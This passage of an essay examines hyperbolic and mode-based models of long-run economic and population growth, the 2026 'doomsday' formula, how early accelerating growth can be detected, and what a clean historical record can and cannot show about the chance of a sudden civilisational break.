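A post called *Hyperbolic growth* lists how long world output took to double. The first doubling after the start of the Common Era took about 1,000 years and the second about 600. The next six took 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15 years, the last ending in 1975. On average, each took a little over half as long as the one before. Growth then slowed, with the next doubling taking 20 years and the one after that even longer.

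### More people, more inventions

*Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) explains the long acceleration by combining two old ideas. The first, from Malthus, is that population grows until there is only just enough for everyone to live on. The second is that more people make more inventions, and an invention costs the same to make however many people use it.

Let $p$ be population and $A$ the level of technology. Income per person is $A/p^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ measures the effect of crowding, as in the English wage equation. People multiply until income falls to a subsistence level $\bar{y}$, so

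$$p^{\alpha} = \frac{A}{\bar{y}}.$$

Now suppose that everyone has the same small chance of inventing something. Technology then grows at a rate $gp$, where $g$ is inventiveness per person. Population grows $1/\alpha$ times as fast as technology, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{g}{\alpha}\,p^2, \qquad p(t) = \frac{\alpha}{g\,(t^* - t)}.$$

Growth is proportional to the square of population. This is hyperbolic growth, and the formula reaches infinity at the date $t^*$, its finite-time singularity. The time left before that date is $\alpha/(gp)$, so it halves whenever population doubles. With 100 years to go, the next doubling takes 50 years, then 25, then 12.5, and infinitely many doublings fit into the century.

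Exponential growth never reaches infinity at a finite date. If population grows by a fixed percentage each year, the thousandth doubling takes as long as the first. Even enthusiasts confuse this with hyperbolic growth, which does reach infinity at a finite date. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, complains that the futurist Ray Kurzweil calls the acceleration of history exponential while printing a graph of a hyperbola.

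Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from a million BC to 1990. Across 37 periods, yearly growth rose by about 0.52 percentage points for each extra billion people, and population alone accounted for 92% of the variation in growth. At the 1960 population of 3.02 billion, that implies growth of 1.58% a year. In hyperbolic growth, the time left before population becomes infinite is one divided by the growth rate. From 1960 that would have been 63 years, which puts the date at 2023.

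Kremer's other test compared the Old World, the Americas, Australia and Tasmania, which lost contact with one another when seas rose at the end of the last ice age. The larger regions had room for more people, so on his model they should have progressed faster, and by 1500 the larger a region was, the more advanced its technology. But four regions are a very small sample, and they also differed in other ways that matter, such as which plants and animals people could domesticate.

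### Friday 13 November 2026

Kremer was building on the work of three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a formula for world population that reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They had no economic model. They reasoned that crowded animals compete for food, whereas people can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might grow faster than a smaller one. They then fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, the earliest from the time of Christ:

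$$N = \frac{1.79 \times 10^{11}}{(2026.87 - t)^{0.99}}.$$

The exponent is so close to 1 that the formula is almost exactly Kremer's hyperbola, and its typical error was about 7%. The 0.87 is the fraction of the year elapsed by 13 November, von Foerster's birthday. The date had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the exact day was presumably a joke.

The engineers made a more serious claim that the forecast was stable. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have used the same formula to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. But run backwards, the formula puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

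The table compares the formula with what happened. Yearly growth on the formula is 0.99 divided by the number of years left.

| Year | Population on the formula | Actual population | Growth on the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4.0 billion | 4.5 billion | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

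Writers disagree about when population left the curve, mostly because growth left it about twenty years before the total did. Korotayev puts the departure in the early 1970s, just after growth peaked at about 2.1% a year. But growth had been ahead of the formula until then, and the extra people kept the total ahead for years afterwards. In 1987 Umpleby published an article in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that the total was still ahead in 1994, halfway to the date. *End of the world in 2026?* plots the formula against the data and puts the departure at around 2000. Anyone who watched only the total would have thought the forecast was on course long after the acceleration had stopped.

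Population growth stopped accelerating because people became richer. In Kremer's simplest model, population keeps up with technology instantly, so income never rises. Real populations can't grow that fast, so once technology improved faster than population could grow, incomes rose, and at high incomes people chose to have fewer children. In Kremer's fuller model, rising incomes eventually end the acceleration without any famine or collapse.

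Human biology would have ended the acceleration soon afterwards anyway. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America with one of the highest birth rates ever recorded, grew by about 4% a year in the early twentieth century. Under the formula, growth passes 4% a year in 2002. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* makes a similar point about doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years, but adds that the limit might not hold if machines could replace human labour.

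The date has now passed. About 8.3 billion people were alive on 13 November 2026.

### Later dates

The economy can grow without more people, so slower population growth didn't settle whether a sudden break was coming. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) fitted hyperbolic curves with added oscillations to population, world output and share prices. The oscillations speed up as the critical date approaches, which they put at 2052, give or take ten years. They interpreted that date as a change to a different kind of growth, not a point where anything would become infinite, and thought the slowdown since 1970 might be the start of the change.

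Their date is uncertain. Without the oscillations, their best fits gave 2078 for population and 2067 or 2068 for two American share indices. Curves with the date fixed at 2030, 2040 or 2050 also fit the population figures tolerably well. If both acceleration and slowdown count as signs of the coming change, it is hard to see what could count against it before 2062.

In 2020 David Roodman, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built random shocks into a model of world output over the past 12,000 years. The median date at which output became infinite in his model was 2047. He didn't take the infinity literally, but he thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the result, because growth could accelerate a great deal without output becoming infinite.

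The economist Robin Hanson doubts that growth ever followed a single curve. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) describes history as three periods of steady exponential growth. World output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it would eventually double every 6.3 years under industry. This model had an average error of 1.7%, against 10% for the best hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. It fits better partly because it has more adjustable parameters.

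Hanson then asked how fast a fourth mode might be. Farming was about 246 times faster than hunting, and industry 144 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by those ratios gives 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. He called the estimate remarkably precise, but the range is narrow because he had only two or three past ratios, which happen to be similar. In his alternative model, a plain sum of four exponentials, the next doubling time could range from about 18 days to four years.

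The preferred model has also fit later growth poorly. Hanson thought the world was partway through a slow transition to the industrial growth rate, with output doubling about every 15 years around 2000 and growth accelerating. Growth has since averaged roughly 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years.

### How good is the evidence for a curve?

*Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a 2020 post by the researcher Ben Garfinkel, challenges the ancient figures behind all these estimates. Garfinkel doubts that growth accelerated steadily, and suggests it may have been slow and uneven for thousands of years and then sped up once, around the Industrial Revolution. In that case, no long-run law of growth predicts a date for a singularity, and there is only one modern speed-up to learn from. In a comment below the post, a writer who is apparently Roodman concedes that "the data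 are so bad" that advanced statistics may add little to ordinary argument.

Population estimates are uncertain enough to leave open whether the population grew or shrank between the years 1 and 1000. Kremer's table lists 170 million people in the year 1 and 265 million in the year 1000, or growth of about 0.04% a year. Johansen and Sornette use about 300 million for the year 1. If they are right about that year and Kremer is right about the year 1000, the population shrank.

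The data sets also overlap. Kremer took his population figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) reports that Angus Maddison, the best-known historian of world output, drew heavily on the same atlas for his estimates before 1500. Brad De Long worked out early world output from Kremer's population figures, and both Hanson and the Johansen and Sornette team used De Long's series. It is therefore not very impressive that population and output seem to point to the same date, since for most of history the output figures come from the population figures.

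Kremer's partial answer was that random errors in the figures would tend to hide a link between population and growth rather than create one. He also found the same link in three other sets of estimates. This is good evidence that growth is far faster now than in ancient times, which hardly anyone disputes. The evidence is not enough to set a date for infinity, which depends on the exact shape of the acceleration.

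Other writers have looked for the curve in lists of great events. The physicist Theodore Modis compiled 27 milestones, from the first stars to the internet, and Kurzweil used his list. In Moscow, Alexander Panov independently compiled a list of 20, with no sources in common. Korotayev found that hyperbolas fit both lists almost perfectly, reaching infinity in 2029 for Modis's list and 2027 for Panov's. He thinks this reflects a real law of evolution, though he expects the acceleration to end in a slowdown.

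The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested a duller explanation, which is that people remember recent events in more detail than distant ones. Imagine a historian who picks one important event from about 10 years ago, one from 20, one from 40, one from 80 and so on. The gap between neighbouring events is always proportional to their age, so the number of events per year is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\text{constant}}{\text{years before the present}}.$$

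That is a hyperbola, and it reaches infinity on the day the historian writes the list, whatever happened in history. Modis counted his dates back from 2000, and Panov calculated the date of the singularity as 2004. Two modern authors can share this habit without reading any of the same books. Memory can't explain population growth, so the objection applies only to the lists.

### Can growth hit a ceiling first?

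Modis himself rejects the singularity. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that natural growth always follows an S-curve,

$$X(t) = \frac{M}{1 + e^{-a(t - t_0)}},$$

which looks exponential at first and then flattens towards a ceiling $M$. He shows that world population between 1900 and 2009 fits such a curve very well.

Modis is probably right that nothing physical grows for ever, but S-curves are poor at predicting where the ceiling is. When he fitted one to population since the time of Christ, he got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people in about the year 2700. He also thought that the internet boom was over, and put the ceiling for internet use at 72% of people in the United States, and at 33% outside the United States and the European Union, until a second wave some years later. But growth never paused, and by 2025 about three-quarters of the world's people were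 online.

A ceiling on growth also doesn't limit its speed. Modis himself estimates that a trend that has begun to affect society seriously still has a seven- to fourteenfold increase ahead of it. If the world economy grew sevenfold in five years and then stopped growing for good, its growth would follow an S-curve but would still be far too fast for most institutions to keep up with.

Other changes to the models also remove the infinity but leave growth explosive. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) derives hyperbolic growth from the combining of existing ideas into new ones. It shows that the infinity appears only when the formula treats time as continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, it is explosive but always finite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proves something similar for a model in which research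 tools improve themselves. Any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it, however short, prevents the infinity. Growth can still be extremely fast. With a three-month delay and the paper's example settings, the total number of doublings so far itself doubles about every six months.

### How much warning would there be?

A smooth hyperbola gives a great deal of warning, because anyone who measures doubling times can see them shrink. Suppose the slowest essential institution needs twenty years to adapt, as the legal system did in the example of the longevity medicine. When forty years are left before the singularity, the next doubling takes twenty years. Officials who acted then would have twice the time they needed. If they waited until a doubling took five years, they would be too late, because only ten years would remain.

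They might well wait, because most of the change comes at the end. A quantity on course to reach infinity in 200 years takes 180 years to grow tenfold. The next tenfold increase takes 18 years, and the third, which accounts for nine-tenths of the thousandfold rise, takes less than two. A person who ignored the curve would have done fine for most of the period.

Accelerating growth can lead to a hard singularity, but only if it continues until the growing quantity doubles faster than people can respond, and people fail to act on the trend beforehand. World population never grew that fast. At its fastest, around 1970, it was on course to double in about 33 years.

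Hanson's modes would give less warning, since growth stays steady until a new mode takes over. In Overcoming Bias' *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the next change to take less than five years and to leave an economy that doubles at least monthly. If the new sector simply adds to the old economy and doubles every two weeks, it would grow from 1% of the old economy's size to equal size in about 13 weeks. Even if someone spotted it at a millionth of the old economy's size, only about 40 weeks would remain. By the same arithmetic, farming took some 6,000 years to grow from 1% to equal size, so the same pattern was harmless at that speed.

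Real growth is also noisy, so an early acceleration can look like chance. Li and colleagues worked out how soon an observer could tell acceleration from chance. In their model, improvements arrive at random times. Each multiplies capability by the same factor, and higher capability makes the next improvement arrive sooner on average. The observer has to decide whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate, which means ordinary exponential growth, or at a rising rate.

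If each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate by $\ell$, the number of improvements the observer must see is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{3.19}{\ell^{2/3}}$$

for a 5% chance of error either way. This holds when $\ell$ is small. The evidence builds up slowly at first and then quickly, in proportion to $\ell^2 n^3$, because each new improvement departs further from the steady rate than the last.

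The size of the steps matters most. The table uses settings from a model of automated AI research, with an initial doubling time of roughly four and a half months. Li and colleagues offer the figures as illustrations, not forecasts.

| Each improvement raises capability by | Improvements needed | Average time until detection | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
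| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% (a tenfold jump) | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

An observer notices the acceleration with about 60% of the expected time remaining if progress comes in many small steps, but with almost none remaining if it comes in a few large ones. It therefore matters somewhat more whether worse versions of an invention come first, since a long series of small improvements would also make the acceleration easier to see.

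The observer in this experiment is unrealistically well informed. She knows the original rate, knows how large the acceleration would be if it were happening, and sees every improvement as it arrives. Someone who didn't know the original rate would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues haven't proved that figure. If the observer knew only that the acceleration was greater than zero, no fixed number of observations would guarantee a low error rate, because a very slight acceleration looks just like none. But a real observer might have evidence the model leaves out, such as knowledge of what researchers are about to try.

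Detecting the acceleration also doesn't reveal the date. Even if every setting is known, the forecast never becomes more precise relative to the time left. When each improvement is a doubling, the remaining time averages 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, but the middle 90% of outcomes run from 2.1 to 7.1 times. To have a 95% chance of finishing a twelve-month response, people need to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. In the illustration it starts at 4.5 months, which is already too short.

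## How much does the absence of past cases prove?

None of the transitions, disasters, inventions and growth spurts in the historical record passes all four tests for a hard singularity. Plenty of people find this reassuring. Set out in full, their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. No hard singularity has happened in a very long time.
2. The near future will resemble that time in the ways that matter.
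3. A hard singularity is therefore unlikely soon.

Hanson makes a similar argument about technology. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks AI is unlikely to arrive without much warning, because past innovation has consisted mostly of small advances, with occasional bigger ones. The LessWrong user "taw" went further and dismissed the singularity as another belief in the coming of a new world. By taw's count, no such belief has come true so far.

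The argument turns out to be very strong for some dangers and nearly worthless for others.

### What zero events can prove

A surgeon who has done fifty operations without a death hasn't shown that the operation is safe. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded fellow surgeons of this in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when many were reporting no deaths, or even no complications, from keyhole surgery.

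But a clean record does count against high risks. If a disaster has the same small chance $p$ of happening each year, the chance of getting through $T$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^T \approx e^{-pT}.$$

The longer the record, the luckier people must have been if $p$ was high.

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied this to our species. They asked how high the yearly risk of extinction from natural causes could have been, given that *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the risk were about 1 in 14,000 a year, $pT$ would be about 14 and the chance of lasting that long would be roughly one in a million. If it were 1 in 87,000 a year, $pT$ would be 2.3 and the chance would be one in ten. They concluded that the yearly risk is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000 and probably below 1 in 87,000.

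This method has the advantage of covering any natural hazard without a list of them, so it includes those scientists haven't thought of yet as well as asteroids, eruptions and diseases. A longer record gives a tighter bound. Starting from a 315,000-year-old fossil found in Morocco lowers the weaker bound from 1 in 87,000 to 1 in 137,000. Starting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, two million years ago, lowers it to 1 in 870,000, though only if earlier human species faced much the same risks as ours.

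Other evidence fits these bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite mammal extinction rates of up to 1.8 per species per million years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year. They count 18 mass extinctions in the past 541 million years, an average of one every 30 million years. Very large eruptions are more frequent, occurring every 17,000 years by one estimate, so our species has presumably lived through about a dozen.

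All this concerns extinction, but a hard singularity might leave everyone alive. The useful record of hard breaks in general covers only the much shorter period in which people would have noticed one.

### The rule of three

Statisticians have a shortcut for clean records. They look for the risk at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance. Setting $e^{-pT}$ equal to 0.05 gives $pT = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so

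$$p \approx \frac{3}{T}.$$

This is the rule of three, and $3/T$ is the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. The table applies the rule to four records that end in 2026 and assumes that none of them contains a hard singularity.

| Clean record | Years | Upper bound on yearly chance | Chance in a century at that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 | 0.15% |
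| Since the invention of writing | 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 6% |
| Since about 1760 | 266 | 1 in 89 | 68% |
| Since 1945 | 81 | 1 in 27 | 98% |

The choice of row depends on the cause. Asteroids threatened the first humans as much as they threaten people now, so the top row applies. The second row suits a danger that needs large, settled societies. A danger that comes from industry belongs in the third row, and one that comes from nuclear weapons belongs in the last. There the record is so short that it can't exclude a risk that would make disaster within a century almost certain. For a technology ten years old, the exact calculation allows a risk of 26% a year, and for one three years old it allows 63%. (The shortcut itself is only good for about thirty trials or more.)

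None of these figures is a forecast. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn against treating the bound as an estimate. Their example is a new dye that radiologists inject before a scan. The old dye caused a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye has had one. The rule of three puts the new dye's risk below 1.8%, a bound twelve times the old dye's known risk. A doctor who expects the two dyes to be broadly alike, and is 95% sure beforehand that the new dye's risk is below 0.75%, would estimate that risk at about 0.02% after seeing the 167 results.

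The doctor can do this because she knows about the old dye. Without such knowledge, the estimate depends mostly on how one chooses to express ignorance. A common choice is to treat every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 as equally likely beforehand. After 81 clean years, that gives a 55% chance of at least one hard singularity in the next century. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 33%. Both are respected in statistics but rather unreasonable here, since each puts half its weight on values of $p$ above one half, as if people in 1945 should have thought a hard singularity every other year quite likely. Winkler and colleagues point out that when the count is zero, different ways of assuming nothing give very different answers. A short clean record is therefore consistent with both low and high risk, and anyone who cites it as support for either probably already believed it.

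### Events that leave nobody to record them

A well-known objection to taking comfort from our survival is that any species looking back at its own history will find that it survived, because a disaster that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. This bias is called an observation selection effect.

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) considered disasters that would destroy the Earth or everything near it. The most extreme is vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at the speed of light and so arrive without any warning. They argued that life's survival for nearly four billion years can't show that such disasters are rare. Even if they sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any living observers would have to be in a region that had escaped so far.

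They looked for evidence free of this bias and found it in when the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilising events were common, few regions would stay intact for long, and most observers would live on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed fairly late, so they could rule out an average interval between sterilising events of less than 2.5 billion years with 95% confidence, and of less than 1.1 billion years with 99.9% confidence.

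Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, extended the worry to disasters that people might survive, such as giant eruptions and asteroid impacts. Ćirković had made an earlier version of the argument in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007), where he also pointed out that the impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs had to fall within a narrow size range for humans to exist today.

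Suppose a catastrophe has chance $P$ of happening in some period, and humanity has chance $Q$ of surviving it. Among histories that still contain people at the end, the share with a catastrophe in them is

$$\frac{PQ}{1 - P + PQ}.$$

That is smaller than $P$, because the worst histories have dropped out. Dividing $P$ by this share gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

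$$\eta = \frac{1 - P + PQ}{Q}.$$

In their example, an enormous eruption has an even chance of happening in each million years, and humanity's chance of surviving it, $Q$, is one in ten. The survivors' record would show an eruption in only one period out of eleven, so the true chance is 5.5 times the naive estimate. This ratio, $\eta$, grows without limit as $Q$ approaches zero. They concluded that nobody should trust the historical record to estimate the chance of events that would certainly kill everyone.

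### Is the shadow real?

Several critics think this bias doesn't exist. Toby Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, compares our situation to that of people on a planet where past catastrophes affect the colour of the sky, but people are there to see it either way. Those who see a blue sky will on average have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. But once they have read their history books, they learn nothing more about the danger from the colour of the sky.

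Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, develops the most thorough version. Jack lives on Earth, where an eruption could end all life. Jill lives safely on Mars and studies Earth's history. Only Jill could have discovered that an eruption had wiped out everyone on Earth. They both find the same eruptions, none of which ended all life. Jill can obviously use this record to estimate the rate of eruptions in the ordinary way. Thomas argues that Jack can too, because he has the same evidence, even though he could never have found a record of extinction.

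On this view, the earlier calculation is mistaken because it takes survival for granted and treats only the number of eruptions as evidence. Survival is itself evidence that the eruption rate is low. Suppose Jack and Jill find one eruption in eleven periods, and humanity has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption. They want to compare a true rate of 1 in 11 with one of 1 in 2.

| | If the rate is 1 in 11 | If the rate is 1 in 2 | Which rate gains |
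|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving all eleven periods | 39% | 0.14% | The lower, by 281 to 1 |
| Chance of exactly one eruption, given survival | 9.9% | 39% | The higher, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Chance of both | 3.9% | 0.05% | The lower, by 72 to 1 |

Ćirković and colleagues looked at the effect in the middle row, which is real. But the effect in the top row is much bigger, and overall the evidence favours the rate that Jack observed.

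Thomas makes the same complaint about vacuum decay. The plain method takes the universe's 13.7 billion years at face value and puts the average interval above about 4.5 billion years. Tegmark and Bostrom avoided that method and reached a weaker limit of 2.5 billion years.

Thomas's case seems convincing, though it depends on how one should reason about one's own place in the world. Jack knows he is Jack and Jill knows she is Jill, but Thomas holds that this difference has no bearing on the rate of eruptions. He concedes that philosophers disagree about the principles behind that step.

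The bound on natural extinction holds either way. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that science might take so long to develop that anyone able to do their calculation would have a long history behind them, however common extinction was. They tried several models. When the ability to do science arises at a random time, the correction only loosens the bound from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000, even if that ability usually takes far longer than 200,000 years to appear. If the risk of extinction were high, the few species to develop science would be the ones that did so quickly, so they would look back on short histories, whereas ours is long.

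The bound fails only if science takes a nearly fixed time of almost 200,000 years to develop. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible, partly because some African groups showed modern behaviour more than 100,000 years before others did. Thomas thinks the correction was unnecessary.

The dispute hardly matters for hard singularities that leave survivors. When $Q$ is 1, $\eta$ is also 1 and there is no bias. More generally, $\eta$ can never exceed $1/Q$, so for an event that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, the true rate is at most 1.11 times the apparent one. Selection can hide a lot only when the event usually leaves no observers. A sudden change in how everybody lives, or a plague that killed nine people in ten, would have left plenty of descendants to study it. The absence of such events from the record is still evidence, provided the record would show them.

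### Could a prehistoric case have gone unnoticed?

For most of the past 200,000 years, the absence of known cases might not prove that none happened. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues concede that the archaeological and climate evidence around the Toba eruption can't rule out a severe but brief catastrophe followed by a quick recovery.

Such an event could easily go undetected. If a disease killed 90% of a population and the survivors then multiplied by 1% a year, the population would recover in about 230 years, well within the usual dating error for a site 50,000 years old. The crash would also leave little genetic trace. A population with $N$ breeding members loses about $1/(2N)$ of its genetic variety in each generation. If 20,000 breeding people fell to 2,000 and took nine generations to recover, they would lose at most about 0.2% of their genetic variety, far too little to notice today.

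So the early part of the record should count for less. If archaeologists had a chance $d$ of recognising a hard break in a given stretch of the past, each year of that stretch counts as only $d$ years of evidence without a break. Suppose, as a guess, that $d$ is 10% for the 195,000 years before writing and 100% afterwards. The effective record is then 19,500 + 5,000, or 24,500 years. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the risk of 1 in 8,200 a year, which is higher than the 1 in 67,000 from the undiscounted record but still low.

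The discount may be too harsh, because an event that passed all four tests would have been harder to miss than a plague. Plague survivors who went back to hunting the same animals with the same spears could still use nearly everything they knew, so the plague would be a near miss that lacked depth. A change deep enough to qualify would probably have altered what people ate, made or built, and those things last in the ground. A new language or religion might have left no trace, but to qualify it would have had to spread on foot to nine in ten people, across several continents, faster than anyone could respond.

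That last point is a good reason to believe there was no hidden case, but it also makes the absence of past cases much less informative. Evidence favours one theory over another only when they predict different things. Someone who thinks the world is safe from hard singularities and someone who thinks they become likely once everyone is connected to everyone else would both expect no human-made ones in the Stone Age. Thousands of years without one therefore don't help settle their disagreement.

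### Choosing what to count

A base rate depends on the reference class, the set of past cases used to estimate the chance of a new one. Yudkowsky complains in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* that people choose the class that suits them, which he calls "reference class tennis".

Yudkowsky gives three examples. If the singularity belongs with prophecies of a new world, as taw thinks, their record of failure suggests that nothing will happen. Hanson groups it with the appearance of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, so he expects another jump to faster growth across the whole economy. Yudkowsky himself would compare it to the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design, and would conclude that people who expect things to go on roughly as before will look far too cautious. Each class is fairly easy to defend, but they lead to very different forecasts.

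Base rates work well in the right conditions. Students who expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline finished one day before it, as they had in the past. Yudkowsky accepts that a forecaster should ignore a student who says this time will be different, because there are many past cases and they resemble one another about as closely as they resemble the new one. Farming and the origin of life don't meet those conditions. He would rather reason about causes and accept vague predictions.

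Hanson replied in the comments that he had given many arguments besides his growth figures. In his view, both sides reason from abstractions, which should be judged by how well grounded they are. He prefers abstractions close to what we can observe, since long chains of reasoning about hidden mechanisms can go wrong in more places. This is a fair defence of using base rates, but it doesn't show which reference class to use. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Model Combination and Adjustment*, praises its advice to use several classes and to say "an outside view" instead of "the outside view".

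Taw's reference class is the weakest of the three because it counts beliefs. A thousand failed prophecies show mainly that prophets are unreliable, and they don't measure how often sudden changes happen. Hanson's class is better, but only partly reassuring. He writes that his past transitions "appeared with little warning", so the base rate suggests that another would also come as a surprise. The lack of warning did no harm in those cases only because the transitions were slow.

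What we count as a trial matters as much as which reference class we choose. The rule of three treats each year as a separate trial, which is sensible for asteroids. But if the danger comes from great transitions, a quiet century in the middle of the Stone Age doesn't count as a trial.

| What counts as one trial | Hard singularities so far | Upper bound per trial |
|---|---|---|
| A year since *Homo sapiens* appeared | 0 in 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
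| One of AI Impacts' ten large technological jumps | 0 in 10 | 26% |
| A great transition in human life | 0 in 3 | 63% |

All three rows describe the same history. Someone who expects another great transition can't use the figure in the top row, and in the worst case the bottom row allows, that transition is more likely than not to be hard. There have also been hard changes for isolated peoples, who often suffered them on meeting a far more powerful outside force, as in the Americas after 1492. Whether those cases are relevant depends on whether anything could have the kind of advantage over the whole species that Europeans had over the Taíno, and counting past cases can't show whether that is possible.

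### The chicken and the turkey

Bertrand Russell warned against trusting a clean record in *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), where he described a chicken whose keeper feeds it every day until the day he kills it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, retold the story with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007). Each meal strengthens the turkey's belief that people are looking after it, so it is most confident just before it is killed, on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving.

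If the turkey has had a thousand good days, the rule of three puts its daily risk below 0.3%. The arithmetic is correct, but the rule wrongly assumes that the risk is the same every day.

Russell didn't conclude from the story that learning from experience is foolish, though people often tell it that way. He argued in the chapter *On Induction* that the past success of such learning can't justify it, because we have experience only of "past futures" and the question is whether "future futures" will be like them. Surprises can't refute it either, since improbable things can happen. A probability is always relative to what one knows. Someone who has seen only white swans may reasonably think that all swans are white, but should become less sure on learning that colour varies a great deal within many species. The chicken needed more knowledge of the same kind, which Russell called "more refined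 views as to the uniformity of nature".

The turkey story is also convincing partly because everyone knows how it ends. A pet parrot that has been fed regularly for a thousand days has the same data as the turkey, and it is right to be calm. The two birds differ in why people feed them. The turkey was being fattened for slaughter, so each day that added to its record of safety also brought its death nearer.

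For natural hazards, humanity resembles the parrot, since a century of prosperity doesn't make an asteroid strike more likely. For human-made dangers, it somewhat resembles the turkey. The same growth in knowledge and trade that made the period since 1760 so successful also produced nuclear arsenals and put almost every city within a day or two of an infected passenger. *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (MacAskill, 2020) quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote that "the world has never changed as fast" as in the last two centuries. If he is right, the years in which new dangers have been possible are also the years least like those before them.

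The comparison with the turkey is limited because the farmer intends to kill it, and nobody has such a plan for humanity. People, unlike turkeys, can also look for the reasons behind their good fortune and change course.

### Old causes and new ones

For causes that have been around as long as people have, the argument from absence works. It rules out a natural extinction risk of even 1 in 1,000 a year, unless modern conditions have made the risk much worse. Anyone who claims that natural disease now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year must believe that modern life has multiplied the old danger by at least 14, using the strictest bound from Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, or 870, using their most optimistic one. Faster travel may have increased the danger somewhat, but a factor that large needs an explanation. The evidence on hard breaks with survivors is weaker because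 the prehistoric record has gaps, but it still points to a low rate.

The record helps much less with new causes, as researchers on natural risks mostly acknowledge. Tegmark and Bostrom exclude most human-made disasters from their limit, and Ćirković and colleagues observe that deep history is seldom much help with them. To illustrate how far natural and human-made risks may differ, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand would end in human extinction, the risk that year was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strictest bound on all natural causes together. This is only an illustration, because Kennedy's odds were an impression and the one in a thousand is an assumption, though neither number is unreasonable.

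The past can sometimes help us estimate the risk from a new cause, if nature has already produced similar events. Before physicists at Brookhaven in the United States began smashing heavy atoms together in a new collider, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. The collider was untested, but cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years, at least a thousand times as often. Tegmark and Bostrom combined this with their limit on how often sterilising events occur, and put the yearly risk from such machines below one in a trillion.

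One could also count inventions instead of years. Every invention was untested once, and none has yet caused a hard singularity. If there have been 300 important ones, the rule of three puts the chance for each below 1%. At a 1% chance each, a century that produced another hundred would have a 63% chance of at least one hard singularity, close to the 68% in the row for the years since 1760. Dividing the same history by invention instead of by year doesn't add any evidence.

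We can still learn a modest amount from a short record. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the world has been fragile since 1945, meaning that a hard break has had a 2% chance of happening each year, and a 90% chance that the risk has been practically zero. In a fragile world, the chance of going 81 years without a break would be $0.98^{81}$, or about 19%. Since no break has happened, the person should lower the 10% to about 2%. If the world became fragile only ten years ago, because of some recent technology, the chance of seeing no break is 82%, and the 10% falls only to about 8%.

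When a cause has no record, people have to work out what it would do. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, for example, physicists calculated whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

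## Could AI bring the first hard singularity?

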